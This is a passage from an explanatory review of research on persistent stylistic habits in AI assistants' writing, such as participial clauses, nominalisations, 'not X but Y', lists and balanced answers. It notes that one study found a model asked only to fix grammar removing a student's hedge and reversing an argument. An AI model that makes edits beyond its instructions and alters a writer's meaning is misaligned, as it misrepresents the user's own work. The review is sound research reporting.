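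Even a recognisable sentence pattern is hard to count. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines the construction in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia argues that if preference training can increase the use of single words, it can do the same for a construction, but acknowledges that this is an inference. When two people labelled candidate examples in Italian text, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the examples Boggia's automatic detector flagged, 82 per cent were correct in model-written text but only 17 per cent in human text, where most were ordinary contrasts. Raw counts would therefore greatly overstate how often people use the construction, and could hide a real difference between people and models.

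Filtering has the same problem. A developer can delete nearly every training example that mentions a goblin and lose little of value, but deleting every example with "could" would remove many of the most careful answers, and a model trained on the rest might state guesses as facts. The Codex instruction works partly because it is usually obvious whether a goblin is relevant. An instruction to hedge only when a claim is uncertain would require the model to accurately estimate how uncertain the claim is.

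## Which habits hold across subjects, genres and instructions

Some of the most persistent habits of chat assistants are grammatical ones that most readers couldn't name. A user might ask ChatGPT to stop mentioning goblins, but hardly anyone thinks to ask for fewer participles. These grammatical habits remain when the genre, the developer or even the instructions change, while lists and balanced answers often disappear when someone asks for something else.

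A habit may hold across subjects, across genres such as news reports and film scripts, or across models from different developers. It may also persist when the user's instructions go against it. A habit can hold in some of these ways but not others. For example, an assistant might use bullet points in advice on every subject but never in a short story. Subject and genre are also hard to separate. An experiment that changes the genre usually changes the subject too, since genres as different as podcasts and physics papers rarely cover the same topics.

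### How to count grammar

Much of the evidence on genre relies on a list of 67 features that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988 to describe how kinds of speech and writing differ. They include contractions, past-tense verbs, pronouns and average word length. For most features, a program labels each word's part of speech, counts how often the relevant pattern appears and divides by the length of the text.

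Two of these features, nominalisations and present participial clauses, are especially common in assistants' writing. A nominalisation is a noun formed from a verb or an adjective, such as "development" or "robustness". Programs usually find nominalisations by endings like "-ment", "-ness" and "-tion". A present participial clause is a phrase built on an "-ing" verb and attached to the main sentence. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) quotes a GPT-4o sentence with two such clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

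An invented pair of sentences shows the effect:

> The town closed its pool because repairs cost too much, and swimmers were annoyed.
>
> Consideration of repair costs led to the abandonment of the town's pool, prompting frustration among swimmers.

The first sentence has neither feature. The second has much the same meaning, but it contains three nominalisations and ends with a participial clause.

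Biber also found that certain features tend to occur together, and grouped them into six dimensions. The first runs from "involved" text, with many pronouns, contractions and present-tense verbs, to "informational" text, with many nouns and long words. Conversation is usually near one end and academic prose near the other. Biber's list of features includes some softening words, such as "almost", but not bullet points or balanced answers.

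### Matching a human sample

Reinhart and colleagues took thousands of human texts from six genres: academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and TV scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text and compared their continuations with the author's next 500 words. The four assistants, two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3, used participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations about 1.5 to 2 times as often. The table gives the rates for the larger GPT-4o.

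| Feature | GPT-4o's rate, as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 |
| Clauses with "that" as the subject ("That it rained is clear") | 2.6 |
| Nominalisations | 2.1 |
| Phrases joined by "and" | 1.9 |
| Passives that don't name who acted | about 0.5 |

The researchers had told the assistants to continue in "the same style, tone, and diction", so the habits persisted despite an instruction and a long example. The two Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates, but they received only the text, without an instruction, a weakness shared with other comparisons of base models and assistants. Size made little difference, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant had much the same habits as the 8-billion one.

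Other features depended on the model family. GPT-4o used words like "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while every version of Llama 3 used them less. These words soften a claim, though they aren't always hedges. Llama joined whole clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and GPT-4o did so less often.

Classifiers using only Biber's features could usually tell one model's text from human text with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy, even on a different collection from the one they were trained on. They did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, where only those trained on text from assistants, not base models, beat chance. That test changed both the model and the genre, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

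### Starting without a sample

Prompting a model with half of a human text gives it a strong hint about style. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) avoided this by describing only the situation, such as who was talking and about what. They tested seven open assistants from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and BBC news.

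Every model used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people did in every genre, except the two Qwen models when they wrote stories. All the models also used longer words than people did in all five genres. This is the best evidence that these habits hold across genres and model families. In the story experiment, though, the researchers began the assistant's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which may have contributed to these habits by prompting an assistant's style.

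Some habits appeared in only one genre. In academic introductions, all the models split more infinitives than people did. In conversation, they more often used constructions like "the house in which she lived", which few people say aloud.

To compare whole sets of texts, Nieth and colleagues combined the 67 features into one distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

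Here $k$ measures how similar two texts' features are, $x$ stands for human texts and $y$ for the model's, and each bar is an average over pairs. The distance is large when texts resemble their own group more than the other group. Two samples of human writing were almost always within 0.0025 of each other, and no model came that close to human writing in any genre.

Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. The main exception was the smaller Llama model, which improved greatly on stories and news but still fell short of the human range. A Qwen model came closest to human writing on conversation, stories and news, and Apertus came closest on academic and how-to writing.

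*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found more nominalisations and present participles in model-written statistics reports than in reports by either students or experts, so the overuse of these features isn't simply a sign of expertise.

How much an assistant's style stands out depends on the genre. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) used 600 of Reinhart and colleagues' texts, each with the author's continuation and an assistant's. A program chose the continuation closer in style to the opening. It picked the human one every time for podcasts but only 55 per cent of the time for academic articles, where guessing would give 50. The assistant's style is still detectable in academic articles, since GPT-4o, acting as a judge, picked the human text 73 to 87 per cent of the time.

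### A benchmark of stylistic variation

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, also had models continue human texts, but compared them on Biber's six dimensions. Human writing shifts within a text too. The second parts of these texts were more informational than the first, by an average of 1.5 points. The benchmark therefore uses the change between the two human parts as its yardstick:

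$$b_d = \frac{\text{average of } (v_{\text{human}} - v_{\text{model}})}{\mathrm{SE}_d}$$

Here $v$ is a text's position on dimension $d$, and $\mathrm{SE}_d$ is the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a high score shows that a shift is real but can make it look larger than it is. With 500 texts, for example, a score of 22 would mean a shift of about one standard deviation.

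Most of the 16 models moved English texts towards the informational end of the first dimension and towards explicit reference, which means spelling out what a text refers to instead of relying on words like "here" and "then". They matched people better on how narrative a text was. The most human-like model overall was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, whose shift was about as large as the change between the two parts of the human texts. davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, matched the way people refer to things particularly well. Reinhart and colleagues' results for smaller Llama models were similar.

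The clearest genre effect appeared between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that continued text directly and one that worked through chat. On the first two dimensions, their fiction differed greatly, while their press and academic texts were roughly the same. Both versions had been through RLHF, so this is a comparison of two assistants and doesn't show that post-training affects fiction most. The true base model, davinci-002, showed no strong genre effect when compared with human writing.

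A system prompt could change a model's style in every genre at once. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given ChatGPT's long standard prompt, its writing was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own writing with a one-line prompt. Some of what readers recognise as ChatGPT's style may therefore come from its system prompt.

The models also matched human style less well in Czech than in English. Even the best Czech score was about as bad as the worst English ones. The gap is hard to measure exactly because the Czech analysis uses eight dimensions instead of six. If every dimension shifted equally, the two extra dimensions alone would make the overall distance from human writing 15 per cent larger.

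### When users ask for minimal edits

Someone who wants to keep their own style might write the text first and ask a model only to correct it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had revised their own work. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for edits ranging from a general revision to the minimum necessary corrections.

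| Part of speech | Students' own revision | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | typically under 5% change | up 57–90% | up 40–87% |
| Pronouns | typically under 5% change | down 40–60% | down 31–56% |

Asking for minimal edits made surprisingly little difference. If a draft had 50 pronouns, even the model that cut the fewest would have left about 34 in an essay of the same length. The expert's comments may have worked against the instruction, since some concerned evidence and reasoning, which a few corrections can't fix. But the students had the same comments and changed their drafts far less.

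These habits don't necessarily make a text more cautious, since an assistant can remove a writer's hedges and balance as well as add its own. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars because the advantages didn't outweigh the problems. Asked to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed. In another essay, GPT-5 mini was asked for a general revision and cut a remark that both sides had valid points. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

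All these edits concern one subject, and each came from a single request. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found a similar tendency in another field when GPT-3.5, now a very old model, polished 3,000 passages from research papers. The revised passages had longer words and a less varied vocabulary. In a small pilot, 20 experts still tended to find them clearer and more exciting, so readers don't always dislike a persistent habit.

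Even the stronger instruction to imitate a particular person doesn't reliably work. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus and GPT 5.2, a sample of one person's product reviews to imitate. Some prompts included detailed guidance on style. Most models' reviews remained largely separate from the human ones on a measure of style. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied many sentences and phrases from the samples. The researchers infer that each model has its own preferred words and phrases. This part of the study measured overall similarity, so it doesn't show which habits persisted.

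### "Not X but Y" in Mandarin

Some habits depend heavily on the model. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin form of "not X but Y". Chinese readers associate it with AI writing, as English readers do with "it's not X, it's Y". The study gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and to 12 open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

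| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters |
|---|---|
| Five commercial models | 2.38 to 8.68 |
| Human writing | 0.942 |
| Twelve open models | 0 to 1.41, with ten below 0.5 |

The commercial models used the phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people, while most of the open ones used it less than people did. This difference may have little to do with being open, because the open models were also older and probably much smaller, and several were base models. The human figure is uncertain because it is based on only 38 uses, and the people were answering different prompts.

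The phrase "not X, but Y" is useful when someone might believe X. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just upgraded the CPU and seen no improvement, but the contrast adds little if nobody has mentioned the CPU. Peng and colleagues had a model classify 307 uses by the commercial models, then audited the labels. They judged 52.8 per cent unnecessary, compared with 33.3 per cent of 33 human uses. Only 1.3 per cent of the models' uses were wrong.

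Part of the model's overuse of the phrase consists of corrections that are each justified. Suppose a model uses the phrase five times per 10,000 characters. At these rates, about 2.6 of those uses would be unnecessary, compared with 0.3 in the same amount of human text. About 2.3 would be justified, which is also well above the human figure of 0.6.

Preferences during training could encourage models to write "not X, but Y". Three of five reward models usually scored this phrasing higher than "Y, not X", even where the correction was unnecessary, while one did the reverse. Two language models acting as judges also tended to favour keeping the phrase, and were no more likely to do so when the context called for it. Among the open models, the phrase became more common after SFT in all five families, and again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version. These increases fit the theory, but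 they are too small to explain the commercial models' rates, as most of the open models still used the phrase less than people did.

### When the prompt demands a yes or no

Balanced answers are much easier to suppress than participles. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models a user's opinion on one of ten topics, then asked a question and told them to answer yes or no with a brief explanation. The topics included abortion, the French Revolution and gravity. In some prompts, the user also asked for evidence that supported or challenged their opinion.

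Between 0 and 11 per cent of answers avoided both yes and no, depending on the topic, model and settings, and most of these rates were zero. The answers that avoided both were mostly about abortion and LGBT rights. Most models answered yes or no even when asked whether the medieval thinker Averroes was the greatest philosopher. On opinion topics such as abortion, the models' explanations also tended to leave out the other side's arguments.

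When the user stated an opinion without asking for support or criticism, Gemini 3 Pro avoided a verdict 7.6 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Nano 2.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.1 per cent. Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Apertus always gave one. These figures include refusals and hedged replies as well as balanced answers, so the rate of balanced answers alone may be lower.

A forced choice doesn't always work, however. In *MILLSTONE*, Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a stance on gun control. The model, subject and wording all differed from those used by Adas and colleagues, so the reason for the contrast is unclear. The format of a request can also change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* asked four models who was to blame in everyday disputes, using three formats. A model reached the same verdict in all three only 35.7 per cent of the time.

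Assistants can make people's own writing more neutral when the task doesn't demand a verdict. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people without it, an increase that would turn 30 per cent into 51. People chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. But the result fits the yes-or-no experiment, since an open question leaves room for the balanced answer that a direct demand usually rules out.

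### Lists, hedges and long conversations

There is less evidence on lists and hedges. Models usually use fewer lists when directly asked to, as Freeburg's ban on markdown showed. List use may also depend on genre. Llama used many lists in everyday answers and fewer in essays, but that comparison involved two versions of the model and two sets of prompts.

None of these studies properly tested whether habits hold across subjects. Such a test would give one model the same kind of request, such as "explain" or "advise", on many subjects and count the lists and hedges in its replies. Liu and Cohan tested whether a hedge kept its meaning across 11 datasets, not how often a model hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* subtracts the number of uncertain words from the number of confident ones per 100 words of explanation, but compares different tellings of the same dispute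 rather than different subjects.

These studies also don't show how long a style instruction lasts, such as whether a model told in the first message not to use bullet points will still avoid them by the twentieth. Freeburg counted punctuation in single essays, and Abdulhai and colleagues requested each edit once.

The table sets out the evidence for each habit. A dash marks a test that none of these studies ran.

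| Habit | Across subjects | Across genres | Across model families | Against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clauses and nominalisations | Not separated from genre | Holds, except in Qwen's stories | Holds in nearly all | Persists when told to match a sample |
| More adjectives, fewer pronouns | Seen in essays on two subjects | Adjectives mostly hold; pronouns tested only in essays | Holds in models from three developers | Persists under "minimal edits" |
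| Lists and other markdown | – | Probably varies; no matched test | Common, but rates differ | Mostly stops within one reply |
| Em dashes | – | – | Varies widely | Some models obey a ban, others only partly |
| Hedges | – | No matched test | Softening words differ between GPT-4o and Llama | Increase on request; no test of asking for fewer |
| Balanced answers | Avoiding a verdict is concentrated on abortion and LGBT rights | – | Varies | Usually give way to a demand for yes or no |
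| Mandarin "not X but Y" | – | Rates averaged over four kinds of task | High in five commercial models, low in most small open ones | – |
| Any style instruction over a long conversation | – | – | – | – |
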